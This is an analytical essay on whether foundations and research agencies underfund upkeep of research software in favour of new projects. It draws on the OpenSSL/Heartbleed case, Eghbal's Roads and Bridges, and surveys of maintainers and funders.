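# Novelty bias against maintenance in philanthropic research funding

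## What it means to say that funders neglect upkeep

Research software is software written in or for research, such as analysis libraries and simulation codes. Maintenance, or upkeep, is the work of keeping that software working after the first version is finished. Many maintainers say that foundations and public research agencies pay to create tools and then decline to pay for their upkeep, and some funders agree.

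In June 2020, a group made up mostly of fellows and staff of the UK's Software Sustainability Institute, a national centre for research software, published *How do we persuade funders to support software maintenance?* "Research funding focuses on novelty", wrote Tsang, Allard and colleagues (2020). They granted that money for software exists and named three British schemes, but said that such schemes mostly pay for new infrastructure through short projects and attract far more applicants than they can fund. As exceptions, they listed Britain's Collaborative Computational Projects, which have kept some scientific codes going for decades, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the Sloan Foundation and Mozilla, which had all paid for maintenance. Those private programmes, though, in effect offered bridge funding, meaning a short grant that keeps a project alive until longer-term money arrives.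 The group doubted that such money usually followed.

The post is a statement by practitioners and contains no count of grants. The institute, which became the Institute for Research Software on 1 September 2026 (Aragon and Barclay, 2026, *Introducing the Institute for Research Software*), now runs a £5.8 million UK maintenance fund. On its *Research Software Maintenance Fund* page, its staff still make the post's diagnosis that upkeep is hard to pay for because much research funding focuses on novelty.

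### What the work is, and why code needs it

Maintenance means keeping an existing tool or dataset usable by fixing bugs, adapting to changes in the software a program depends on, answering users' questions, and reviewing changes outsiders propose. A maintainer is a person responsible for this work, paid or unpaid. Outsiders can propose changes because much research software is open-source, meaning anyone may use, change and share the code for free.

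The line between maintenance and new development is not always clear. In *Overview of research software funding landscape*, Barker and Katz (2022) divided the life of research software into a research and development stage and a maintenance and support stage. They put "adding new features" in the maintenance stage but noted that some people would count it as new development. A funder who pays for a major upgrade can therefore describe the grant as maintenance or as new development.

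Code does not wear out, but a program that worked last year can fail because the software it depends on has changed. *Sustainable software and reproducible research* (Hinsen, 2017) gives the standard explanation of this problem and calls it software collapse. Scientific programs are built in layers, with operating systems and compilers at the bottom, then general scientific libraries such as NumPy, then the tools of a particular discipline, and finally the scripts written for a single project. Each layer depends on those beneath it. When a library's developers rename a function or change what it returns, every script that relied on the old behaviour stops working or, worse, gives a different answer. Hinsen compared this to an earthquake bringing down a house, because the damage starts in the foundations. Some of the changes come from outside science, through security fixes and shifts in commercial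 technology, and others come from scientists who alter their own shared libraries.

Attempts to re-run old code show the effect, though mixed with other faults. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) reports that only 13 of 39 frozen projects could be evaluated at the first attempt, and 24 after limited repairs. In *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF*, Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues (2025) ran 460 scripts posted online by social scientists and psychologists, and 119 (about 26%) finished without error. The other 74% did not all fail because of decay. Of the 264 projects examined, 261 had no file listing the packages the code needed, and many scripts pointed to folders on the original author's computer. Such code would have failed on a colleague's machine the day it was posted. Changed dependencies certainly cause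 some failures (those catalogued in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) include outdated package interfaces and altered function behaviour), but none of these studies measures what share.

AI tools are also changing how much work upkeep takes, probably in both directions, so older estimates of its cost may be unreliable. Coding agents can now do some of the work of getting old code to run. But Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* that such tools produce research code faster than people can review it. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes maintainers under the same strain. For example, the developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after a rise in AI-generated ones, each of which took hours to check.

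Not all code is worth maintaining. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that a small analysis script need not outlast its purpose, and that a tool may lose its users when a better one appears or a line of research ends. Yehudi, Antonioletti and colleagues (2021), in *A path to the light*, ask funders and researchers to plan for the orderly closure of software, since people grow attached to what they have built and come to think they should maintain whatever they can. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues also point out that activity measures can class a small, finished tool as abandoned when it has nothing left to fix. A list of inactive projects is therefore poor evidence of neglect unless somebody also checks which of them people still need.

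### Project grants and operating money

The form of a grant matters because upkeep has no natural end. A project grant pays for a defined piece of work with an end date, while an organisation may spend general operating support on anything, including rent, salaries and repairs. *Understanding and advancing research software grant funding models* (Katz, Jensen and Barker, 2026) describes how a typical small or medium-sized tool starts under a research grant and still needs work after the grant ends. The project then alternates between periods when a new grant pays somebody and periods when volunteers do what they can while also looking for the next grant.

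People made this complaint about charity funding long before it was made about research software. Thomas David, then an executive at the California Wellness Foundation, argued in *Grant Makers’ Focus on the New Is Getting Old* (2001) that foundations' obsession with the new forced charities to invent projects to stay open. He also described the resulting charade, in which applicants make ordinary running costs look innovative. His foundation had just moved most of the money in most of its programmes to operating costs.

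Other foundations report that they have since moved the same way. *Flexible, Reliable Funding*, based on a 2025 survey by the association Grantmakers for Effective Organizations, puts the median share of grant budgets going to operating support at 38%, after years at around 20%. Project support remains the most common type. Of the foundations surveyed, 93% offer it, while 77% offer any operating support. Candid, which gathers data on nonprofits, found a median of 32% for 2022, with individual foundations ranging from zero to 100%. It also found that foundations define operating support differently.

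None of these percentages measures upkeep. An organisation with unrestricted money may spend it all on a new venture, and a tool that two volunteers maintain in the evenings may have no organisation to receive such money. A project grant can pay for three years of bug fixes if the funder accepts that as a project.

### Three claims in one complaint

The claim that funders neglect upkeep can mean that upkeep gets too little money from all sources, that foundations prefer new projects to old ones, or that this preference is a mistake given the foundations' own goals. People who make the claim tend to switch between these meanings, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

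Showing that upkeep is underfunded requires counting every source of support, including companies, universities, governments and volunteers' time. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* reports an October 2026 tally of 23 critical open-source projects. Eleven had only one or two maintainers, and money was scarce or absent. These are mostly general-purpose components with millions of users, and Tsang and colleagues observe that research tools have far smaller communities to fall back on. But having few maintainers does not prove underfunding without a standard for how much money is enough, and no such standard exists. Katz (2020), in *How much should software maintenance cost?*, had heard 5% of development spending suggested but knew of no evidence for it. Other useful evidence includes surveys of maintainers, records of what happens to tools that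 people still use after a grant runs out, and failures such as the 2014 security hole in the encryption library OpenSSL.

Testing whether foundations prefer new projects requires comparing what they fund with what they could have funded. Barker and Katz made a rough comparison of this kind for funders in general. They gave 11 examples of programmes that pay for developing research software and could find only six that pay for maintaining it. The gap is suggestive, but they counted programmes rather than money. Only one private foundation appears on each list (Wellcome for development, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative for maintenance), so the comparison bears mainly on public agencies. Barker and Katz also thought that most money for new research software comes through ordinary research grants, where it is hard to total.

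Grant records are also unreliable because applicants adapt to funders. Yehudi and colleagues describe maintenance as close to a taboo word in grant applications, because reviewers take it to mean "incremental". If maintainers hide repairs inside proposals for new features, the records will understate how much upkeep foundations pay for. The records also omit maintainers who never applied. In 2007 the charity evaluator GiveWell invited established charities to apply on the strength of existing programmes but, according to GiveWell's *Here's to fear of failure*, still received large numbers of proposals for entirely new ones. GiveWell attributed this to habits that foundations had taught. That may be right, but a foundation's grant list still reflects the proposals it received as well as what its staff wanted. Two kinds of evidence avoid this problem: the response when a funder opens a call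 for maintenance alone, and experiments that change only whether a proposal is for something new.

Novelty bias is the error of funding a new project when spending the same money on upkeep would have done more good by the funder's own aims. A strong preference for new projects is not enough to establish this error, since a foundation whose purpose is to find untested ideas may be right to spend nearly everything on them. The case that funders make this error rests on the claim in *Developing open-source software for bioimage analysis* that upkeep is among the cheapest ways to help science, because a few people's work improves the analyses of thousands. The argument is plausible, and I expect it to hold for some tools.

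The argument is plausible for heavily used tools but has little bearing on the average one. It also leaves out additionality, the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. If volunteers or an employer would have kept the tool running anyway, a maintenance grant relieves them but does little for users. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) includes a warning that funders may also prop up poor software that later collapses under technical debt, the accumulated cost of shortcuts and postponed repairs.

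### A new project is not a novel idea

Other research seems at first to contradict the maintainers. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reviews several studies of grant selection and reports that reviewers tend to mark down novel or risky proposals. A randomised study of medical grant proposals, summarised in *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, likewise found that evaluators discounted novelty. An ImpactAlpha opinion piece, *Philanthropy loves innovation. So why is it killing it?*, accuses American foundations of funding safe bets and avoiding bold ones.

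Both complaints can be true, because "new" means something different in each. A new project did not exist before the grant, while a novel idea departs from what the field already knows. Someone can start a new project to build yet another package for a routine task, or add a novel method to a twenty-year-old library. A funder that favours new projects but distrusts novel ideas can end up paying for many new projects based on familiar ideas.

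Grant review can lead funders to neglect upkeep even when reviewers have no taste for daring ideas. *Cycling on the Freeway*, an account of open-source neuroscience software, describes how the US National Institutes of Health has reviewed proposals to continue existing software alongside proposals for new software, with "Innovation" among the criteria. Maintenance scores badly on that criterion however useful the tool is. Experiments on how reviewers treat unusual ideas therefore cannot settle whether funders neglect upkeep.

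### Other explanations

Even a clear shortage of maintenance money would not show that foundations caused it by preferring new projects. The most familiar alternative explanation is free riding. Many groups use the same research tools, but no single group has reason to pay for them alone. Help Net Security's *What public money does to open-source projects* (2026) reports that roughly 96% of codebases contain open-source code and that almost nobody is obliged to give anything back. Free riding explains well why upkeep is short of money in general, including for components that no foundation started. It does not explain why a foundation that has already decided to pay for a public good would choose a new one over an old one, since users would free ride on the new one too.

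A foundation might also deliberately fund new projects and leave their running costs to others. GiveWell reports this defence from Joel Orosz, who wrote a guide to grantmaking and reasoned that individual donors give far more than foundations and can support what already works. GiveWell replied that individual donors have no way to find out what works. In science, foundations often expected a company to take over. According to *Developing open-source software for bioimage analysis*, funding only the early stage may have been sensible for technologies that firms took up after a proof of principle, but open-source software seldom fits that pattern. Funding only the start is a fair division of labour if someone usually takes over when the grant ends. If foundations keep expecting a successor who rarely comes, they are making the error that maintainers accuse them of, but because of a wrong forecast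 rather than a love of novelty.

Funders may neglect upkeep simply because they have too little money. The British schemes that Tsang and colleagues criticised for favouring novel infrastructure were oversubscribed, so many new projects went unfunded too. Public funding has since become less certain. Invest in Open Infrastructure's *Foreword* (2026), which introduces a yearly report on who pays for the shared systems of research, refers to cancelled US federal grants and closed programmes. But scarcity cannot fully explain the neglect. David complained in 2001, after what he called significant growth in foundation assets, and if foundations had ample money and still declined to pay running costs, a tight budget was not the reason. His account is only one executive's view of his peers, so a proper test would track how funders divide money between new and existing work as budgets rise and fall.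 That takes long runs of grant data, like the 25 years behind Invest in Open Infrastructure's *The 2026 State of Open Infrastructure report* (2026).

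## Case report: OpenSSL and the report Roads and Bridges

The best-known evidence that vital software goes without upkeep comes from a failure in OpenSSL, a free library of encryption code that lets websites carry passwords and card numbers safely. A group of security experts in Britain started it in 1998, building on an Australian project, and by 2014 two-thirds of all web servers used it. Nadia Eghbal's *Roads and Bridges* (2016), a report for the Ford Foundation, opens by describing OpenSSL's finances in 2014.

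Steve Marquess, a security consultant to the US Department of Defense, assumed that OpenSSL had a large, well-paid team until he learned that Stephen Henson, who had worked on it since 1998, earned a fifth of what Marquess did. Marquess set up an organization to collect money for the project, but donations never exceeded $2,000 a year. Consulting and contract work brought in more, though always less than $1 million, and much of that went to servers and security testing, which could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The rest paid one full-time salary, Henson's.

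In April 2014 an engineer at Google found a flaw in OpenSSL, soon nicknamed Heartbleed, that let attackers read passwords and card details from vulnerable servers. A 2011 update had introduced the flaw, and nobody had noticed it for years. Reviewing changes is part of maintenance, so the case does concern maintenance, but it is not typical of research software, where the most common problem is old code that stops working.

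About 200 people responded with roughly $9,000 in donations. Marquess appealed to companies and governments, arguing that OpenSSL needed at least six full-time staff. Larger gifts followed, the biggest being $160,000 from Smartisan, a Chinese phone maker. The Linux Foundation, which despite its name is a trade association with corporate members, also set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to pay for security-related software. Thirteen companies pledged nearly $4 million to it over three years. By the time Eghbal wrote, OpenSSL had enough money for four full-time employees for three years. OpenSSL (2023) credits the initiative with funding two full-time people for three years and a security audit, so other donors presumably paid for the other two employees.

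### How OpenSSL pays for itself now

Halfway through those three years, Marquess feared that OpenSSL would end up worse off than before Heartbleed. The developers had stopped taking contracts so they could work on the library, and the clients he had spent years finding had gone elsewhere. A short grant can damage the income a project will need when the grant ends. jlericson (2025) wrote in *Using Conway's Law for good* that "the problem remained" after the initiative's money ran out.

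Support contracts eventually solved much of OpenSSL's funding problem. OpenSSL had found sponsorship too small and unstable to hire people on, and since 2020 the contracts have been its main source of income. By August 2023 it had just over 70, enough to pay eight full-time consultants. Many customers wanted fixes for versions that OpenSSL had otherwise stopped supporting, and others wanted a government-recognised security certificate under their own brand. These companies would not donate to maintain old code, but they paid for it under contract because they got something that other users did not get for free.

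Two organisations now share the work. The commercial OpenSSL Corporation earned all its 2025 revenue from support contracts, had 21 staff and finished the year close to break-even (OpenSSL Corporation, 2026). The non-profit OpenSSL Foundation relies on gifts. Its first annual report thanked Bloomberg, Microsoft and other sponsors for helping it expand its paid staff (OpenSSL Foundation, 2024). The hosting company is*hosting, itself a sponsor, names Cisco, Amazon's cloud business, the British domain registry Nominet and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency among more recent supporters. None of the supporters it names is a private grantmaking foundation like Ford or Sloan.

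The German money paid for upkeep. According to Arab48's *اكتشاف الثغرات أسرع من إصلاحها* (2026), it brought in two engineers to help with a backlog of bug reports and requests, and the project dealt with 1,188 of these in a year. In most of the recent months, new ones still arrived faster than the developers could close them, partly because people now use AI tools to search for faults. An OpenSSL insider says in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that the project received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. Only about one report in ten leads to a published vulnerability, but an engineer has to investigate the others too.

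OpenSSL was short of money in 2014 and now has far more, from companies, customers and a government agency. That is encouraging for other security software, but few research tools have customers who need a certificate or a support contract for an old version.

### What Eghbal blamed

Eghbal had worked in venture capital and had assumed, like her friends there, that open-source software was well supported. She changed her mind after reading blog posts and public discussions and talking to developers, who kept suggesting others to talk to. Her acknowledgements name 39 people who agreed to be cited or gave her their views. These sources are good evidence of how maintainers experience a shortage of money and what they think causes it, but poor evidence of how common the shortage is, since contented maintainers have less reason to write about funding and developers tend to suggest people from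 their own circle.

Eghbal called the available information about which projects need support "mostly anecdotal", because nobody can say who uses a free library unless the users disclose it. Even accounts of OpenSSL's staffing differ. Eghbal counts one full-time employee, while Christopher Allen, who co-wrote the first version of an encryption standard that OpenSSL implements, told her that a quarter-time engineer had maintained it.

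*Roads and Bridges* gives several reasons why open-source maintenance is hard to fund. The first is free riding. Many people also believe the problem is already solved, because they think of successful firms such as Red Hat. Few people outside the open-source world know there is a problem. Within it, a volunteer culture makes developers feel guilty about asking for money. The projects are also scattered across hundreds of groups, and often nobody can tell which will be useful until they become popular.

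None of these reasons is a preference for new projects, so the report is much stronger evidence that upkeep is underfunded than that funders favour novelty.

Eghbal comes closest to the second claim when she discusses crowdfunding and bounties, which are cash prizes for a specified piece of work. Andrew Godwin, a developer of the web framework Django, raised £17,952 on Kickstarter for database work, reaching his target in less than four hours. He later concluded that crowdfunding does not suit open-source work in general, partly because the task must be completely defined in advance. Eghbal thought that both methods could pay for new features but suited routine maintenance poorly. This creates a bias towards new work even if nobody finds new work more exciting. A foundation that insists on clear deliverables could acquire the same bias. But the funders in these examples were developers and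 companies, so the examples are only indirect evidence about foundations.

Eghbal says little about private foundations in her closing chapters, and nothing she says there supports the charge of novelty bias. Mozilla announced a $1 million programme in October 2015, and its first grants went to nine existing projects that Mozilla relied on. The Sloan and Moore foundations were looking for ways to connect universities with the maintainers of data science software. These funders had already taken an interest in the problem, so they may not be typical. Eghbal instead associates universities with starting new projects, such as the statistical language R.

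She also describes how the US tax authority singled out open-source groups for extra scrutiny when they applied for charitable status. In June 2014, after nearly four and a half years, it turned down the Yorba Foundation, which made Linux software, on the grounds that commercial entities could use the software too. American foundations find it easiest to give to registered charities. In OpenSSL's *Sponsorship and Donations*, the project tells donors that its non-profit company does not qualify as one. SPI (2025), a charity that handles money for software projects, has since invited OpenSSL to become an associated project so that SPI can accept donations on its behalf. The same rules apply to new software, but a new research tool often starts inside a university that already has charitable status. Tax law could therefore tilt foundation money towards new tools even if foundation staff had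 no preference.

### The comparison with roads

The title *Roads and Bridges* compares digital infrastructure to physical infrastructure. Eghbal cites a Congressional Budget Office figure that over half of US government spending on transport and water infrastructure goes to maintenance. Support for digital infrastructure is much harder to find. When the Ford Foundation introduced her report, it asked readers to imagine a bridge whose safety depended on one volunteer checking the screws.

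The comparison is a useful reply to anyone who thinks builders can ignore upkeep as a minor cost. It is much weaker as a criticism of foundations, because governments provide the road money in Eghbal's figure. Governments own public roads and can raise taxes to repair them, whereas free software, as the Ford Foundation pointed out, belongs to no one in particular, so no one is responsible for maintaining it.

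A single total for all government spending also does not show who pays for what. If a national government pays mostly for construction and local governments pay mostly for repairs, the national budget alone would suggest a strong preference for new roads, even if the roads were in good condition. A list of foundation grants could mislead in the same way if someone else had agreed to pay for upkeep.

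Eghbal mentions the industrialist Andrew Carnegie, who paid for free public libraries, as a champion of public infrastructure. Carnegie funded new buildings almost exclusively, but he usually required the town to commit money every year to run them. Because of that condition, favouring new buildings was not an obvious mistake. Funders of new research software could ask universities for a similar commitment.

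The figure of one half is not a target for software either. A country that already has most of the roads it needs will spend heavily on repairs, while programmers are still writing many of the libraries that people will need. Eghbal herself notes that software differs from bridges because no central body can plan it, and that some projects should decline as better ones replace them.

Her strongest argument for paying for upkeep is that existing tools have already proved useful, so a funder need not bet on an unproven idea. That is a real advantage, but a tool's total value is different from the value of spending another $100,000 on it. OpenSSL was enormously valuable in 2013 with one paid developer. A funder needs to know how much a second developer would have added, and Heartbleed suggests that OpenSSL would have gained a great deal from one.

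### What the foundations paid for next

The Ford Foundation had said it was working with Sloan and others to act on Eghbal's recommendations and would soon announce its first grants. In January 2019 the two foundations announced $1.3 million for 13 projects, which by the Ford Foundation's count involved 34 researchers. In a later round, described in the Ford Foundation's *Major Philanthropies Tackle Inequality by Strengthening How Open Source Code is Developed*, the Open Society Foundations, the Omidyar Network and Mozilla joined Ford and Sloan in giving another $1.3 million to 13 more projects.

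Both rounds paid for research about digital infrastructure. The second included work on whether projects are less likely to last when contributors feel unfairly treated. Studying why nobody pays for maintenance is different from paying for it, so a maintainer with a backlog of bugs could reasonably find the choice frustrating. The foundations responded to a shortage of upkeep by funding 26 new projects, which looks like a version of the habit that maintainers complain about.

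There is still a case for funding the research. Eghbal had asked for better data on which tools people use and who maintains them, because funders cannot otherwise tell which projects are short of help. The $2.6 million was also small compared with the need. The Core Infrastructure Initiative had raised more than that from companies, and its support for OpenSSL's two developers still ended after three years. The research may have done more good than the same sum spent on bug fixes if it persuaded governments or companies to pay for upkeep, but if nobody changed their spending because of it, the maintainers' complaint is fair. Tsang and colleagues also list Sloan among the private funders that had paid for maintenance by 2020, so these grants were not all that the foundations did.

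### One famous failure and many quiet survivors

The single case of OpenSSL disproves the idea that a widely used tool will always attract the money it needs. Estimating how often underfunding leads to disaster requires knowing about equally underfunded projects that did not fail, and those rarely make the news.

Many critical open-source projects probably have few developers. In IT Brew's *Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech* (2026), the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman says that the 500 most used open-source projects usually have between one and five developers each. The tally of thinly staffed critical projects that Tom's Hardware reported also suggests this. Failures as serious as Heartbleed are much rarer than such projects, and Marquess wrote that the mystery was why it had not happened more often. Perhaps a few developers are enough for most libraries, or perhaps many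 libraries contain serious flaws that nobody has found yet. Heartbleed went unnoticed for years, which gives the second explanation some support.

Some of Eghbal's other examples also have causes besides a lack of money. Shellshock, a set of security flaws in the Bash command-line tool, fits her argument quite well, since the flaws went undetected for at least a decade and a single developer had maintained Bash since 1992. But left-pad, a few lines of code that hundreds of other projects depended on, became unavailable because its developer deliberately withdrew his work after a trademark dispute with the company that distributed it. The Python tool Setuptools had problems for years, partly because its original developer resisted other people's fixes. A maintenance grant would not obviously have prevented either problem.

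Paid staff do not guarantee secure software either. Eghbal cites a finding that paid developers do more than 80% of the work on the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. According to IT Brew, the kernel still had 5,803 published vulnerabilities in 2025, more than Windows and macOS combined, though attackers are known to have exploited only one. Such counts depend partly on how hard people look for flaws and how readily a project publishes them, so they are a poor measure of neglect and do not prove that funding is useless.

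A better test would choose tools by how widely people use them, record who pays for their upkeep, and follow all of them for several years. For research software, it would also need to look for failures that go unreported, because an analysis library that starts returning slightly wrong numbers may spoil many studies.

Famous failures influence where money goes. The Core Infrastructure Initiative concentrated on security software after Heartbleed. *Linux Foundation secures $12.5 million to strengthen open source security* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies gave $12.5 million for open-source security as AI tools flooded maintainers with reports of flaws. Most research tools have little to gain from such programmes, because neglecting them usually leads to a broken or mistaken analysis rather than a security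 breach.

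## Surveys of software maintainers and of funders

Several researchers have surveyed maintainers and funders to learn how many maintainers are short of money and how funders think about maintenance, which the history of OpenSSL alone cannot show. The answers mostly fit the maintainers' complaint, but very few questions cover a funder's choice between new and existing work.

### Researchers with American grants

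The survey most relevant to the complaint covers researchers in the United States. *A survey of the state of the practice for research software* (Carver and colleagues, 2022) asked how people build, use and pay for research software, as part of a project to design a national research software institute. The team emailed 33,293 researchers with grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and 39,917 with grants from the National Institutes of Health, whose projects involved research software and had received more than $200,000. They also wrote to mailing lists of research software developers and asked recipients to pass the invitation on.

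About 1,100 people answered. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so Carver and colleagues could not calculate a response rate. It was certainly low, because even if every respondent had come from the two lists of grant holders, fewer than 2% of the people on those lists would have replied. Most respondents were university faculty, and 77% had worked in research for more than ten years. Only 8% said they develop software without also using it for research. The survey is therefore better evidence about senior academics who write some code than about full-time maintainers.

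Carver and colleagues asked respondents to rate how well current funding supported different phases of a program's life, from 1 (insufficient) to 5 (sufficient). Ratings were spread fairly evenly for developing new software and for modifying or reusing existing software, but leaned towards insufficient for maintenance. This is the best survey evidence that upkeep is harder to pay for than new work, because the same people rated both, and someone who simply thought science needed more money would have rated every phase low.

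Respondents who develop new software also rated how well their funding covered particular tasks, including fixing bugs, testing, writing documentation, developing new features and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). For every task, fewer than 35% gave a 4 or a 5. New features were also below 35%, so a good part of the shortage these researchers describe is a shortage of money for software of any kind.

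The survey also asked researchers about their grant proposals. Of 834 people, 450 (54%) had included funding for software. Carver and colleagues report that 48% included the cost of developing new software, 29% the cost of maintaining it and 22% the cost of reusing existing software. These percentages probably understate how many people request money for maintenance, because they seem to be shares of all the choices people made rather than shares of people. Respondents could choose more than one kind of cost, and the three counts (342, 209 and 159) add up to exactly 710, the denominator Carver and colleagues used. If the people choosing were the 450 who had included software funding, then 76% of them had asked for money for new software and 46% for maintenance.

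Requests for maintenance funding are common for a cost that reviewers supposedly dislike, and even the lower figure of 29% surprised Carver and colleagues. They did not ask how many of the requests succeeded. Researchers still ask for new development more often than for maintenance, which would leave maintenance with less money even if funders treated both requests alike. They may ask less often because they expect a refusal, or because their project is new and has nothing to maintain yet. Carver and colleagues did not ask why people leave these costs out, but they recommend that someone study the question.

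They also chose not to define the terms in the questionnaire, assuming that respondents would know them. People disagree about whether "maintaining" includes adding features, so respondents with a broad definition might report more money for maintenance than those with a narrow one, even if their grants were identical.

The survey provides little evidence about private foundations. NSF was the largest source of money, at 36%, and respondents' own institutions also provided a significant share. For every other source, at least three-quarters of respondents reported receiving nothing. NSF's prominence may partly reflect whom Carver and colleagues emailed. Maintainers who say that "funders" neglect upkeep often mean public agencies, and the behaviour of NSF's review panels is weak evidence of how the Sloan Foundation's staff act.

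### Polls, interviews and requests to funders

At a supercomputing conference in 2018, the organisers of a panel on sustaining research software polled the audience about their biggest challenge. *Sustaining Research Software* (Katz, Aerts and colleagues, 2019) reports that, of 52 people, 14 chose funding or resources for bug fixes and maintenance and 14 chose "prioritization of other things". Nine chose a lack of time, seven chose money in general, seven chose a lack of money for restructuring code, and one chose the difficulty of extending the code. Just over half therefore chose an answer about money.

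The poll had no answer option about money for new features, so it cannot show whether new work is easier to fund. The audience had also chosen to attend a session about sustainability. The tie is perhaps the most interesting result, because "prioritization of other things" may describe the developers themselves as well as their funders. When the organisers asked whether people in the audience's own research communities saw sustainability as an unsupported or unjustifiable overhead, 20 said yes and 19 said no. Researchers who see sustainability this way also review grant proposals.

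Funders other than grantmakers also prefer new features. David Pearah, who spoke on the panel, ran the HDF Group, a company that makes software for storing scientific data. He said that consulting was the only way companies like his could pay programmers, and that nearly all new money was tied to new features rather than quality or maintenance. OpenSSL's support contracts are an exception.

In *Research Software*, Kon collected advice for funding agencies considering an international call for proposals. Kon works at the University of São Paulo and with the São Paulo Research Foundation, a public funder. Between November 2022 and January 2023, 280 people took part, most from the United States, Germany, Britain and Brazil. Kon calls maintenance the "most discussed subject" among their suggestions but gives no counts.

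One respondent advised against concentrating on new features, because researchers can already earn credit for those by publishing papers about them. Another thought that paying someone for one day a week over five years can achieve far more than paying them full-time for one year. A third asked the agencies to fund work that needs doing instead of "yet another shiny thing". However, one respondent wanted the money to go to novel and unique proposals that had found no funding elsewhere, rather than to projects that already had plenty.

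The respondents were potential applicants advising a funder, so self-interest could easily explain why they wanted more funding. It less easily explains why they talked about maintenance most, since anyone with an idea for a new tool could have asked for money to build it. Apart from a real shortage of maintenance funding, the most likely explanation is that people who already maintain software are more willing to answer a survey about software funding.

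Interviews suggest that the problem depends on a project's size. Participants in Superbloom Design's *Funding and Sustainability*, a study of open-source projects in science, said that grants typically focus on "newness", so many projects can find money to start but not to continue. The smallest projects, narrow tools built by one person, needed less upkeep. Large tools with many uses had the least trouble because companies would pay the core developers to adapt them. Mid-sized projects struggled most because they had grown on a grant and then had to manage without one.

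One participant had asked a maintainer who was anxious about funding what would happen if the team stopped. The maintainer thought users would probably take over maintaining the software. If so, a grant would have made little difference to users. Maintainers are much better placed to know whether they have money than to know what would happen if they stopped.

More recent statements repeat the complaint without adding much evidence for it. In *pymatgen* (2026), the developers of a 15-year-old materials science library, built mainly by academic volunteers, write that grant agencies strongly favour novel research over upkeep. People from industry and universities who met for *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2026) asked which kinds of funding could support long-term maintenance when its benefits are so spread out that they are hard to measure. Funders who want to see results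 may avoid maintenance for this reason, as well as from a preference for novelty.

### Should a science agency pay for upkeep?

Some people who build research software do not think funders are wrong to favour innovation. *Future Directions of the Cyberinfrastructure for Sustained Scientific Innovation (CSSI) Program* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2020) summarises an October 2019 meeting of researchers about CSSI, NSF's main software programme. Participants observed that grants usually go to innovation rather than support, that there is "no prize" for maintenance or documentation, and that review panels, especially those drawn from particular sciences, tend to put the science first.

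Most participants nevertheless agreed that researchers could not realistically expect the programme to support their software indefinitely. They suggested that mature projects look for industrial partners or sell a commercial version. They also suggested that NSF consider new funding for existing tools that are both popular and innovative, so even the proposed maintenance money would depend on innovation. Another suggestion was to sustain a tool through further grants for innovative work, with maintenance as an overhead, which is much the same disguise that Yehudi and colleagues describe.

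Before the meeting, the organisers asked how long NSF should support a piece of software, and respondents disagreed sharply in their written answers. One person compared software with telescopes and thought NSF should keep paying for as long as the scientific community finds a tool useful. Another pointed to a communication library for supercomputers that NSF had supported for 18 years, but argued that NSF should not pay for maintenance alone, because NSF's role is to promote innovation and research. A third saw no educational benefit in maintaining existing software and concluded that students and postdoctoral researchers could not do it. One respondent wanted a separate organisation for maintenance, with research groups competing to have their software included.

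These answers bear on whether favouring new work is a mistake, because several respondents thought this agency had good reasons not to offer maintenance grants, even though they would be among the first to benefit from them. A science agency with a duty to train students and produce discoveries may be right to leave maintenance to others. This argument applies less to private foundations, which have more freedom to choose their aims.

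### Unpaid maintainers

People discussing open-source software often cite the figure that 60% of maintainers are unpaid. It comes from Tidelift, a company that sells businesses the maintenance of open-source packages and pays maintainers to do the work, so Tidelift gains when businesses believe that maintainers need to be paid.

*Who's paying the maintainers?*, which Grams wrote for Tidelift, discusses the company's mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers. When they had to describe themselves as professional, semi-professional or unpaid hobbyists, 60% chose unpaid hobbyist. Tidelift later asked where their income from maintenance came from and allowed several answers, and only 47% said they were not paid. Grams suspects that many of the self-described hobbyists receive small amounts. Tidelift published both figures, but the 60% reflects how maintainers see themselves as much as whether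 they are paid.

The lower number also fits other evidence better. The Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers* reports that in a separate 2020 survey of open-source contributors, slightly over half of respondents received payment and nearly three-quarters had full-time jobs. Some unpaid maintainers also don't want to be paid. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that the 60% who are unpaid consist of 44% who would appreciate getting paid and 16% who would not want it. The total was also 60% in 2023.

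Maintainers who reported income most often received it from donation schemes such as GitHub Sponsors (25% of respondents), employers (24%) and Tidelift itself (19%). Tidelift's figure would surely be far smaller in a random sample, since about 30% of the respondents were its partners. Only 3% had received money from open-source foundations and 1% from governments. Open-source foundations are mostly organisations that look after software projects, so the 3% is weak evidence of how often grantmakers like Ford or Sloan fund maintainers.

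Tidelift also found that paid maintainers were more likely to follow good practices. For example, 53% of them had several people review each change, compared with 27% of unpaid maintainers. Payment may improve upkeep, but successful projects probably attract both money and reviewers, so the gap likely overstates what a grant would achieve.

The Tidelift survey is well known but of limited use for studying novelty bias. It covers open-source software in general, most of which has nothing to do with research, and it does not compare maintainers with people who start new projects, who very often work unpaid too.

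### What research software funders say they want

Funders describe their priorities in terms that maintainers would mostly welcome. For *Strategic priorities and challenges in research software funding*, Jensen and Katz (2025) surveyed people responsible for research software at funding organisations around the world between December 2023 and May 2024. They started with 71 contacts and had 41 after removing people who had changed jobs or whose colleagues had already answered. Of these, 36 replied, from 30 organisations. Most worked for government funders, and only six of the 33 who reported a source of funding worked for philanthropic ones.

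The published results come from one open question, "What are your organization's top priorities related to research software?" Jensen and Katz sorted the answers into themes. Skills came up most often, followed by software sustainability, open science, and community building. Ways of funding research software and making it more visible came next. Only a few respondents mentioned innovation, such as keeping software up to date with the next generation of large computers or using generative AI in programming.

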